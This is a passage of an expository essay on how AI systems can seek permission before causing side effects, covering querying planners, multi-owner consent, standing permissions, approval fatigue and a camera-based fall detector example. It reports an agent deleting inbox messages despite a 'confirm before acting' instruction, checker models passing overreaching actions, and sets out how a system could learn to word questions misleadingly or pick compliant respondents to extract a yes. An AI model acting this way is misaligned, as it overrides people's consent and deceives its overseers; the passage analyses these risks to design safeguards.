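Neither remedy helps if the system is rightly confident about a matter that isn't its own to decide. A defender of the formula could reply that people value being asked, and that the formula should count this like anything else they value. If not being asked is worse for each of the 152 people by 0.01 points, asking gains 1.52 points from this alone. That is more than the 1 point lost by asking, so the fall detector asks even at a probability of 0.98.

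But the formula still treats the reply as evidence. Suppose answers are right 90% of the time and the reply is "serious". Because the system had given the opposite answer a very high probability beforehand, it calculates an 84% chance that the reply is mistaken. Video still comes out as the better choice, so the system switches the cameras on. This may be sound statistics if it asked in order to learn what people want. But if it was asking for permission, it has overruled a refusal, and only a rule against acting without a yes would have prevented that.

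## Asking for permission to cause a side effect

A system can follow a rule against acting without permission if its planner rejects every policy that would break the rule. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents such a planner for a robot that works for one user. The user gives the robot a goal and perhaps a few warnings, such as not to knock over a priceless vase, but she may forget to mention that an open door lets the cat escape. The robot may therefore change only what it knows she lets it change.

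The method describes the world as a list of features, such as where a box stands or whether a carpet is clean. The robot sorts them into three groups:

- Free features are those it knows it may change, such as its own position.
- Locked features are those it knows it must never change.
- Unknown features are those the user hasn't told it about.

Until the user answers, the robot treats an unknown feature as locked. Under this rule, the fall detector couldn't switch on the cameras even if it were 98% sure that visitors don't mind them.

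### Planning around locked and unknown features

The planner looks for the policy that earns the most reward without changing any locked or unknown feature. For each state s and action a it chooses a number x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot will take that action in that state, with later times discounted. It then solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

under two conditions:

$$\sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s'|s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

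$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{wherever a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value}$$

T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and δ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The first condition keeps the counts consistent, since the robot can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another one. The second excludes every policy that makes a forbidden change, so no reward can outweigh such a change, as a large enough one could under a weighted sum.

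The planner needs a complete list of features and must know what each action does to them. A learning system often lacks that knowledge.

### Which features are worth asking about

Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user's patience, and many of the answers wouldn't matter. In the 2018 paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Three other routes require opening door 2. One of them also involves moving box 1, another involves moving box 2, and a slower one goes around the boxes. Only the user knows whether the boxes hold something fragile.

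A feature is relevant if some combination of answers would lead the best policy to change it. The planner finds these features by locking more and more of them:

1. It treats every unknown feature as free. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet. The best route now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
3. It locks the carpet and box 1. The best route moves box 2 and opens door 2, which makes box 2 relevant.
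4. It locks the carpet and both boxes. The robot goes around the boxes and opens door 2.
5. It locks the carpet and door 2, which closes all four routes.

The building also has a third box and a third door, but they aren't relevant to the robot's planning, so it has no reason to ask about them. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, and the planner skips 11 of them. For example, once it finds that the best route with the carpet locked doesn't move box 2, it doesn't need to plan for the case where both are locked.

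### The question with the smallest worst-case regret

Suppose the robot already has a safe but slow route and may interrupt the user once to ask about two features. For each feature, she says whether the robot may change it. The table gives invented step counts for the four routes and adds a long detour that changes no features.

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 6 |
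| Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 9 |
| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 12 |
| Long detour | None | 20 |

The regret of a question is how much better the robot could have done by asking a different question of the same size. The robot doesn't know what the user will allow, so it looks at the worst case. For a question Q about at most k features, this is

$$MR(Q) = \max_{\pi'} \big[\, V(\pi') - V^*(Q \cap F(\pi')) \,\big]$$

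Here π′ is any candidate policy that changes at most k unknown features, F(π′) is the set of features it changes, and V(π′) is its value. V*(X) is the value of the best policy that changes no unknown features outside X. The robot imagines an opponent who picks a good policy, makes exactly the features it changes free to change, and measures how far the robot falls short of that policy's value after asking its question.

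| Question about | Worst case: the user would allow | Best possible route | Robot's route | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Box 1 and door 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Box 1 and door 2 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Door 2 and box 1 | Carpet | 6 | 20 | 14 |

The other three pairs have a worst case of 12 or 14, so the robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. Like Regan and Boutilier's method, this one needs no probabilities.

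Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot preferred to walk on carpets but always had a carpet-free path along two edges of the grid. It could ask one question before moving. The method always found a question with the smallest worst-case regret, and it scaled much better than an exhaustive search as questions covered more carpets. A greedy method, which builds a question by repeatedly adding the features of whichever route would reduce regret most, often did as well on small questions but did worse on larger ones. The gap was widest for questions about four carpets when all ten were relevant. The choice of method hardly mattered once a question could cover nearly all the carpets.

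Engineers can cut the search short in a larger problem without making the robot less safe. The robot may then ask a less useful question, but the planner still checks the policy it finally follows.

### When the robot has no safe policy to start with

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no known safe detour. Staying still would change nothing but would be useless, so the robot is also required to reach its goal. It asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists and tells the user. It starts with a probability that each feature is free to change, but uses these probabilities only to choose its next question.

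Their small example has two routes. Both need the same shared feature, which is free with probability 0.5, and each needs one more feature of its own, which is free with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about the shared feature first, a no closes both routes and it stops after one question. After a yes, it asks about one of the other features, and if that is locked it asks about the last one. The average number of questions is

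$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$$

It may seem more natural to start with the feature most likely to be free. If the first route's own feature is free, the robot still has to ask about the shared one, which makes two questions. If it is locked, the robot turns to the second route and asks about its own feature, which again has the better odds. A no ends the search after two questions, while a yes leads to a third, about the shared feature:

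$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2) = 2.24$$

The shared feature is the better one to ask about first because either answer makes substantial progress. To find a safe policy, the robot needs a yes on the shared feature and on at least one of the others. To prove that none exists, it needs at least one no on each route. Zhang and colleagues score each feature by the expected share of these two tasks that one answer completes. For the shared feature, yes and no are equally likely. A yes completes half of the first task and a no completes all of the second, so the score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Each of the others has a 0.6 probability of a yes, and either answer completes half of a task, so it scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

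This score can put the wrong question first. If the shared feature is free with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, the score still ranks the shared feature first, and starting there takes 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the other two takes 2.09, because both are probably locked and two noes prove that neither route is safe. A second, slower score estimates how many questions remain and gets this case right.

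The tests ran 200 trials per setting on six-by-six grids with walls and 10 to 14 carpets. Choosing questions by either score took almost as few questions as the best possible order. Computing that order took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than computing either score. On a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, the slower score came closest to a benchmark computed with all the answers known in advance. All of these tests used simple artificial worlds in which every answer was correct.

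*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) objects that a robot that stops whenever side effects are unavoidable is unsuitable for many jobs. If pushing a box around a rug takes ten times as long as pushing it across, the user may prefer some dirt on the rug. The paper proposes a strict order of priority in which the job comes first and avoiding side effects second, but the robot may give up a set amount of performance on the job, called the slack, to reduce side effects. If the best possible time is 20 minutes and the slack is 5, the robot looks for the least damaging way to finish within 25 minutes, and it dirties the rug only if it can't avoid doing so in that time.

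They intend this for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, where it seems more practical than stopping. But the penalty for each side effect depends on how much the user tolerates, and the user may be in a hurry while the rug belongs to her neighbour. Their other proposal avoids this problem more often. In it, a person makes small changes to the surroundings so that the robot does less damage. Here that might mean rolling up the rug, if the neighbour agrees.

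### When the features belong to different people

Both of Zhang, Durfee and Singh's papers assume a single user who can permit everything. The planner therefore guarantees only that the robot will not unpleasantly surprise that user. If the building's operator is the user and marks "people in the lounge are on camera" as free, the system can film all 152 people without breaking its rule. The 2020 paper leaves a robot that answers to several users for future work.

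The planning step could stay the same, because it needs only a sorted list and doesn't depend on who sorted it. The step that moves a feature from unknown to free has to change. Let O(φ) be the owners of feature φ, meaning the people whose permission is needed to change it. A visitor is one of the owners of "people in the lounge are on camera" because of her claim not to be filmed, although no part of the lounge is hers. If the change needs everyone's permission, then

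$$\phi \text{ is free} \iff \text{every person in } O(\phi) \text{ has said yes}$$

If anyone in O(φ) refuses permission to change feature φ, the feature is locked. If no one has refused but someone has yet to reply, the feature remains unknown and the system leaves it alone. The operator's permission counts for the wiring but can't replace the visitor's. If a legitimate body decides for the whole group, that body is the only member of O(φ).

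Some questions can be easier to ask when there are several owners. The carpet example limits each question to two features to avoid overburdening one person. If the carpet, door 2 and the two boxes each belong to a different person, the robot can ask each owner about one feature. With answers on all four relevant features, its worst-case regret falls to zero.

A feature with many owners is harder to settle, and this can affect what the system should ask first. Suppose the shared feature in the two-route example belongs to the 12 staff. By the earlier veto calculation, all 12 agree about half the time, so we can keep the probability of 0.5. Each of the other features still belongs to one person, and the system writes to all the staff at once. Let m be the number of people who share the feature. The average number of people the system has to ask is

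$$\text{shared feature first: } m + 0.7 \qquad \text{others first: } 1.4 + 0.84\,m$$

The 0.84 is the chance that at least one of the other two features is free. If neither is, the system doesn't need to ask the staff. With 12 staff, the system asks 12.7 people on average if it starts with the shared feature, and 11.5 if it leaves that feature until later. The second order involves fewer people whenever the shared feature has five or more owners. But it takes an average of 2.24 rounds of questions, compared with 1.7 for the first. If each round takes a week, that adds about four days on average. The operator has to decide whether asking fewer people matters more than finishing sooner, a choice that doesn't arise when one user answers everything.

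Owners may also attach conditions. The 2018 paper allows a single user to have conditional wishes, such as that interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior ones are shut, although planning for them takes much more computation. With several owners, one person's condition may concern something that belongs to another. A nurse might accept a camera in the lounge only if a colleague agrees to one in the office they share. Until the colleague answers, the lounge camera is neither free nor locked.

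### Finding the owner and keeping to what she allowed

The system must first know who the owners are. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) demonstrated an early approach on a Baxter robot. The robot tries to throw away a red object while clearing a workspace, and someone tells it, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It interprets this as both a rule about the object and a claim of ownership. When a second person later orders it to throw away an object that it treats as the first person's, it refuses and apologises, but it obeys once the second person claims the object as exclusively hers. Asking the owner for permission gives little protection if the system accepts anyone's claim to be the owner.

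*COOL* (2026) has a robot infer ownership by watching who handles what. Borrowed or briefly handled objects can lead to wrong inferences, so the robot can report an owner as unknown or an object as shared, and may then need to ask. The method's real-world test covered one office with a few people and objects. The method also stores long-term records of people, their belongings and where they go, and using it to find out whose privacy is at stake would first require watching everyone.

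An owner's permission also covers less than an engineer might assume. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to somebody else. In the building, "the lounge is on camera" should therefore be at least three features, because a visitor may agree to a live picture but not to the operator storing it or passing it to an outside company.

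Permissions are even harder to manage when one agent serves a group. OAuth, a standard used by many online services, lets software act for one person with some of her permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent has her access to salary data, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. There is no standard way to limit the agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel shares.

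Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, drop the assumption of a single user most directly. Their agent serves N users, each with a utility U_i and a priority weight w_i, and chooses an action a to solve

$$\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

The set F contains the actions that the rules allow. No amount of benefit to one user can justify an action outside F, just as none can justify changing a locked feature. In one of the paper's tests, a model guards confidential records, such as salaries, that only certain users may see. In another, it schedules a meeting that every required person must be able to attend, much as changing a shared feature requires every owner's permission.

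Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, which often failed to prioritize consistently when users' instructions conflicted, leaked more private information as conversations went on, and sometimes scheduled a meeting before they had everyone's constraints. That last mistake would be serious in the building, where it would mean switching on the cameras before every owner had replied. The tests supplied the rules, so they measure how well models follow known permissions, not whether they can work out whose permission they need. The test of conflicting instructions gives priority to the person with more authority. That may suit a company's work plans, but a manager's rank doesn't entitle her to give up a visitor's privacy.

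Most work on permissions for AI agents still deals with what a user allows her own agent to do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, survey 21 proposed systems of this kind and compare them with five commercial agents, finding large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern effects on people who never dealt with the agent.

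Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built for one person that end up involving other people. They counted 118 instances of risk. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of these and had only proposed one for another 70. For bystanders recorded by cameras or microphones, the tested responses mostly filter out voices or crop images. Asking bystanders for consent on the spot and letting them opt out have only been proposed. Chen and colleagues also found no demonstrated safeguard that reliably stops an invalid approval from leading to a real action. More than half of the 58 studies were preprints, and the counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often harm occurs.

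### Harm while the system waits

In the 2018 and 2020 papers, nothing happens while the robot waits for an answer. The 2020 paper explicitly assumes that features keep their values unless the robot changes them. In the building, tenants keep falling, and each month without video adds 1/24 of a serious injury on average. The planner's rule forbids the system from making harmful changes, but it doesn't cover harm that the system could have prevented.

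Bragg and Habli make the objection in general terms, remarking that excessive safety constraints might, under certain conditions, reduce overall safety. They were discussing limits on how a system learns and reconfigures itself, and they offered no measured case. Still, a permission rule is a limit of that kind, and it could do harm when 152 people must answer a question and some of them are away.

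Questions to the same person also delay each other, and the delay grows steeply as she gets busier. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents while they run, models the people who answer as a queue. Suppose questions reach one manager at random and she takes five minutes on average to answer each one. By the standard queueing formula, a question waits about 5 minutes before she starts on it if six arrive an hour, and about 55 minutes if eleven do.

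Much of this harm depends on what the system does by default when nobody answers, which the operator can choose. Besanson requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can rule on it within its "reversibility window", the time in which someone could still undo the action without mounting costs. In his example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager's decision and then lapses. If the system went ahead instead, it would act without human oversight whenever managers were too busy to respond.

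Refusal is a reasonable default for a purchase order because the company can usually place it again the next day, but it is a worse default when somebody may be lying injured on the floor. Bragg and Habli describe a self-driving car that keeps control until its speed and the conditions make it safe to hand over to a human driver. Giving up control at once could cause a crash, even though it might look cautious. So an operator should compare what people lose while the system waits with what they lose if it acts, and consider which loss could still be put right afterwards.

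A robot has less reason to ask about a side effect it can easily undo. The 2018 paper describes "revertible" features, such as a door that the robot may open if it closes the door before finishing. Closing the door took only one extra step, so the robot gained little by asking to leave it open and used its question to ask about the carpet instead. The owner still has to agree that putting things back is good enough, because a cat can escape while the door is open.

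Switching a camera off doesn't undo the recording, so the building's operator should leave the cameras off while it asks about permanent video. In the meantime, it could have staff walk through the lounge more often in the evening. They would notice some falls, and the operator could end the extra rounds as soon as the answers arrived. If the system detects a possible fall at night and the staff member on duty doesn't reply, it can sound an alarm and call a second person. The operator might also want the camera to come on if neither replies, but that would still mean filming people, so those who use the lounge would have to agree to it in advance. Until they do, the operator needs enough staff on call for somebody to go and look.

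## How to put the question to people while the system runs

A standing permission is one people give in advance for a described class of cases, with limits and an expiry date. For example, they might agree that a camera may come on when nobody answers an alarm. A system that has only seconds to act must rely on a standing permission, because nobody can read and answer a question in that time. If there are a few minutes, one person on call can answer, and if there are a few weeks, the operator can ask everyone affected.

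### Seconds, minutes and weeks

Some decisions in the building are urgent, while others can wait. When the motion sensors pick up a possible fall in the lounge at three in the morning, the tenant's injury may get worse with every minute on the floor. The switch to permanent video can wait a month while staff make extra rounds. Permanent video would also burden tenants far more. It would keep the lounge camera on for 8,760 hours a year, compared with 10 hours if 60 alarms a year each turned it on for ten minutes.

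An operator in a hurry might treat the permanent change as an emergency. It is harder to notice when an emergency measure gradually becomes permanent. If the system is rewarded for avoiding injuries and may film whenever it suspects a fall, it could learn to treat more and more movements as suspected falls, until the emergency camera is on most evenings, which nobody would have agreed to. A permission for urgent cases therefore needs a limit on how often the system may use it.

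A full procedure would have seven steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Before the system goes into service, people judge imagined situations | Simulations with artificial users |
| People give standing permissions for urgent cases | Experiments with people, with discouraging results |
| A case outside those permissions triggers a live question | Proposal |
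| The question states the gain, the cost, who bears it, the uncertainty, the alternatives and the default | Surveys and reports of failures support parts of this |
| The question has a deadline | Proposal |
| The operator keeps a record | Proposal |
| A later review can reverse the change | Proposal |

### Questions about imagined situations

Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe ReQueST, a DeepMind method that lets a system learn which situations are unsafe without entering them. It works as follows:

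1. Engineers train a model that predicts how the world responds to each action, using random movements or safe demonstrations.
2. ReQueST uses this model to generate imagined behaviour, and a person scores each step.
3. A neural network learns to predict the person's scores.
4. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the system goes into service and plans its actions to earn high predicted scores.

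ReQueST generates four types of behaviour for a person to score. The first is behaviour on which several copies of the scoring network disagree most. The second has the highest predicted score, which can expose behaviour that the network wrongly rates as good. The third has the lowest predicted score, to teach the network about danger. The fourth is unlike anything the person has scored before.

The tests used simulated users. In a simple navigation task, the system learned to avoid a trap it had never visited, and its crash rate fell to zero. ReQueST also did better than earlier methods in a car-racing video game. But it depends on an accurate predictive model, and Leike and Reddy had tried it only in worlds with fairly simple dynamics.

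In the building, people could watch acted scenes before the system goes live. One might show the camera coming on while a doctor gives a visitor bad news. If a visitor objects to the scene, the operator learns of her objection without having to film her. But people's answers about imagined cases don't always match what they later allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people how an AI assistant should handle several example actions, then had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Among people who approved or denied every action themselves, the outcomes matched their earlier preferences about 75% of the time, even though the whole session took only about 11 minutes.

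People can also answer in different forms, some of which take more effort than others. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose the form. A person might approve or reject an action, pick the safer of two, correct the robot as it moves, or demonstrate a safe action. The robot first groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers showed it to be most wrong about side effects. It then picks the format f with the highest value of

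$$\frac{\psi(f)}{\mathcal{V}_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the effort it takes. V_f measures the remaining mismatch between the person's answers and what the robot has learned from them. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the current round number, n_f is the number of answers the robot has received in format f, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

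Suppose that in round 10 the robot has eight approvals and one correction. The person approves or rejects with probability 0.9, at an effort of 1, and the remaining mismatch is 0.5. She gives corrections with probability 0.4, at an effort of 4, and the remaining mismatch is 0.1. On the first term alone, asking for approval scores higher, 1.8 to 1.0. Adding the second term makes asking for a correction score higher, 2.52 to 2.34, so the robot asks for another correction.

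In four simulated tasks, this method reduced side effects at least as well as competing methods, but it sometimes made the robot much slower. In a room full of vases, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the vases. Corrections worked well even with few answers, but somebody had to watch the robot constantly. Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that every answer is immediate and accurate, and they left tests with real users for later.

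Later work on coding agents has looked more at when to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Hedwig, a tool that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when an agent should seek further input. The paper also cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work partway through a task rather than only at the end.

### Seconds: standing permissions

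A standing permission for the lounge camera might read as follows:

- The system may switch the camera on if the sensors detect a possible fall and nobody answers the alarm within 60 seconds.
- Only the staff member on duty sees the picture. The system stores nothing and switches the camera off after ten minutes.
- The system may do this at most 60 times a year.
- The permission expires after four months, or sooner if the operator changes the camera or the detection software.

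Permission should last only four months because the people in the building change. If newcomers replace 5% of the visitors each month, about 81 of the original 100 remain after four months and only 54 after a year. A year-long permission would therefore end up covering 46 people who never gave it, unless the operator asked each of them on arrival.

Yan tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than case-by-case approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised the same 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow",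 "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote their own rules blocked about 40% of the unnecessary actions, while those who decided case by case blocked about 60%. The difference was mostly due to the rules people chose. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which only postponed the decision, and when asked, the people who wrote them approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

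The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and their assignment to groups was only partly random because the later recruits all went into the group with its own rules. Still, the result is a warning for the building. A standing permission for urgent cases has to specify what the system may do, because if the rule is only to ask, nobody will be able to answer in time.

People may also give far more permission than they need to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some rules allowed any command, and many more allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. As Yan describes it, the ConLeash system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) keeps permissions narrower by reusing an approval only within specified limits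 on the tool and its inputs. Its user study had just 16 participants, so the evidence is thin.

Even a narrow permission fails if the system misjudges which cases it covers. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort software tools into categories, then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The program let through 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar weakness in a model that checks an agent's actions before they run. The model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

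Something outside the learning system therefore has to enforce the limits. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. In the building, a timer in the camera's power supply could cut the camera off after ten minutes, and a simple counter could disable it after the sixtieth use, regardless of what the system has learned.

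### Minutes: one person on call

The system should ask a live question when no standing permission covers a case. For example, the camera might have reached its yearly limit, or the system might have found a new configuration that affects people nobody has asked. If the system needs only information, it can skip a question whose answer isn't worth the interruption.

If there are a few minutes to decide, the system asks whoever is on call. She can go and look, or say that she has just walked past the lounge and the noise was a falling chair. She can also decide whether the case belongs to a class that people have already agreed to, a judgment that Anthropic's checking model often got wrong. But she can't agree to a new kind of filming on behalf of the visitors. If the system needs that, it can't film that way tonight, and she has to send somebody to the lounge.

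The more often the system asks her, the less attentive she may become. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests are for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company published these results while making that checker the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also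 weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Neither point easily explains why similar testers did much worse late in a session.

Independent studies support the same conclusion. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners about permission requests, about 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each reviewer's work to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

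Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality and don't claim to have established the cause. They think the fall in comments fits habit better than well-founded trust.

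Asking fewer and larger questions may help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Closer attention to plans may not explain the whole gap, since a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If the night nurse declines the camera because she is two doors away, she hasn't rejected it for tomorrow. They also recommend that systems avoid treating repeated approvals as a stable preference; the nurse might accept the camera twenty nights in a row only because she is tired.

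Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. In its study of how people use agents, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

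This works for software because people can test code before releasing it and correct many mistakes afterwards. It works less well for cameras, since a visitor can't interrupt a recording she doesn't know about. Replacing the tired human with a more reliable checking model could stop the fall detector from filming outside its permissions, but the model couldn't give permission on the visitors' behalf.

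### Weeks: everyone affected

The switch to permanent video leaves time for a written notice and a discussion. A notice to all 152 people might read:

> We propose to replace the motion sensors in this building with video cameras from 1 March. We expect this to prevent about one serious injury to a tenant every two years, but it might prevent only one in ten years. The cameras would record everyone in the rooms they cover. Staff and visitors would lose some privacy and gain no protection. We could instead install cameras that send only the outline of a fallen person, or add staff rounds in the evening. We will keep the motion sensors unless the people affected agree to the change. Please reply by 21 January. If we install the cameras, we will review them after six months. We can switch them off then, but we may not be able to recover footage that has leaked.

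If the operator leaves the alternatives out of the notice, tenants may accept video because they think the only other choice is more falls. If it leaves out the uncertainty, a tenant may agree because of an estimated benefit five times the real one. People also need to know what will happen if they don't answer, or some will assume that silence counts as refusal and others that it counts as consent.

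*Let the Agent Do It?* supports including limits and reversibility in a request. In its survey, 81% of practitioners were more willing to give an agent access when its scope was clearly bounded, and 69% were less willing to let it delete files. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a request should show how easily people can undo an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of failures and finds that the way users review actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command instead of what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run. A notice that the building will "upgrade its sensors" would also fail to tell people what the change would do.

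None of these studies compared a full notice with a shorter one. People may skim a page of text, since a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they only skim permission requests, which are usually much shorter. The operator could put what tenants would gain and lose, and the default, in the first few lines and hold a meeting for people who want to discuss the rest. A tenant who can't read the notice needs somebody to explain it to her.

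The deadline should allow for people who come rarely. A visitor who comes once a month will probably miss a notice that hangs in the lobby for two weeks. After the deadline, the operator can use another route, such as a telephone call, to try to reach those who haven't replied, but it shouldn't count their silence as a yes. That would change the rule from requiring people's permission to going ahead unless they object, without telling them.

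### Why a system may learn to get the answer it needs

If the learning system writes the question instead of the operator, it may learn to use misleading wording because that makes a yes more likely. Suppose its only reward is one point for each hundredth of a serious injury avoided, and it may use video only after a yes. A year of video earns 50 points. A fair question that gets a yes with probability 0.8 has an expected reward of 40 points, while a question that asks about "enhanced fall protection" and mentions the cameras only in the last line has an expected reward of 50 if it always gets a yes.

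A rule against acting without permission is enough to make a yes worth 50 points to the system, even if nobody rewards it for approval directly. The system can learn to get a yes without understanding persuasion, by varying its questions and repeating those that come before higher rewards. For example, it might start writing just before a holiday, when people are in a hurry, or sending the question to the building manager, who nearly always agrees.

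A system that asks in order to get information has the opposite incentive, to ask fairly, if its reward correctly counts what people lose. In the earlier example, a fair and perfectly reliable question raised the expected result from 4 points to 8. A slanted question that always gets a yes leaves it at 4, because the answer gives the system no information. But if the engineers have left the loss of privacy out of the reward, as they easily can, the slanted question again scores higher.

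Yan's experiment shows how much the context of a question can affect the answer. Participants in all three groups read the same plain description of each action. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 12 of the 34 people who decided case by case (35%) agreed. Among the 35 people who had written their own rules, 17 agreed when asked and another 2 had allowed it in advance, which is 54% even with everyone who had chosen "never" included in the total. The assistant followed a script and gained nothing from a yes, but a system that did gain from one could discover such differences by trial and error and use them.

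Anthropic's engineers took a related precaution with the model that checks Claude Code's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results it has collected. The engineers feared that the agent could persuade the checker to approve something dangerous, perhaps by claiming that the user had already agreed. When they included the explanations and results, the checker did worse on their test of overreaching actions. They suspect that a longer text gives the agent more opportunity to influence the decision. The agent was addressing another model, and nobody had trained it to win approval, so we can infer little from the result about how far a system could sway a tenant.

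The obvious remedy is to have a person with no stake in the cameras write the question in a fixed form, using the system's estimates of falls and injuries. The operator should not write it either, because the operator may save money if people say yes. To test the wording, the operator could send half the people a version that starts with the injuries prevented and the other half a version that starts with the recording. With 76 people in each half, a difference of 20 percentage points would probably be due to the wording, but a difference of 10 could easily be chance. If the answers differ by 20 points or more, the operator should hold a discussion before relying on either version.

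The system shouldn't choose the respondents or the time either. For the permanent change, the people to ask are those already on the list of affected people. For routine questions, respondents can be chosen by rota. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work, and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by the same person. They didn't test either measure. Both might also catch a system that has learned which respondent is most likely to agree.

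Engineers could instead try to remove the incentive from the reward. If the system received 50 points after a refusal too, it would expect 50 points whichever question it asked. Researchers who study how to switch AI systems off safely call this kind of correction utility indifference. The correction requires an accurate estimate of what the system would have earned after a yes. If the estimate is too high, the system gains by provoking refusals. Even an accurate correction gives the system no incentive to ask a clear question, so somebody still has to check the wording.

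### Keeping a record and reversing the change

The record should contain the exact wording of each question, when it went out, who received it, who answered and what they said. It should also contain the predictions in the notice, so that people can later compare them with what happened. Reward Reports, the documents that an operator updates throughout a system's life, would be a sensible place for this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so the record shouldn't rely on the system's own account alone. The log of when the lounge camera was on should come from its power supply, and people should be able to read it.

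The night camera is fairly easy to review. The morning after each use, a staff member can note whether anyone had fallen. If only 6 of the 60 uses in a year follow real falls, the people who gave permission may want a less sensitive trigger, or they may decide that finding six people who had fallen justifies 54 needless recordings.

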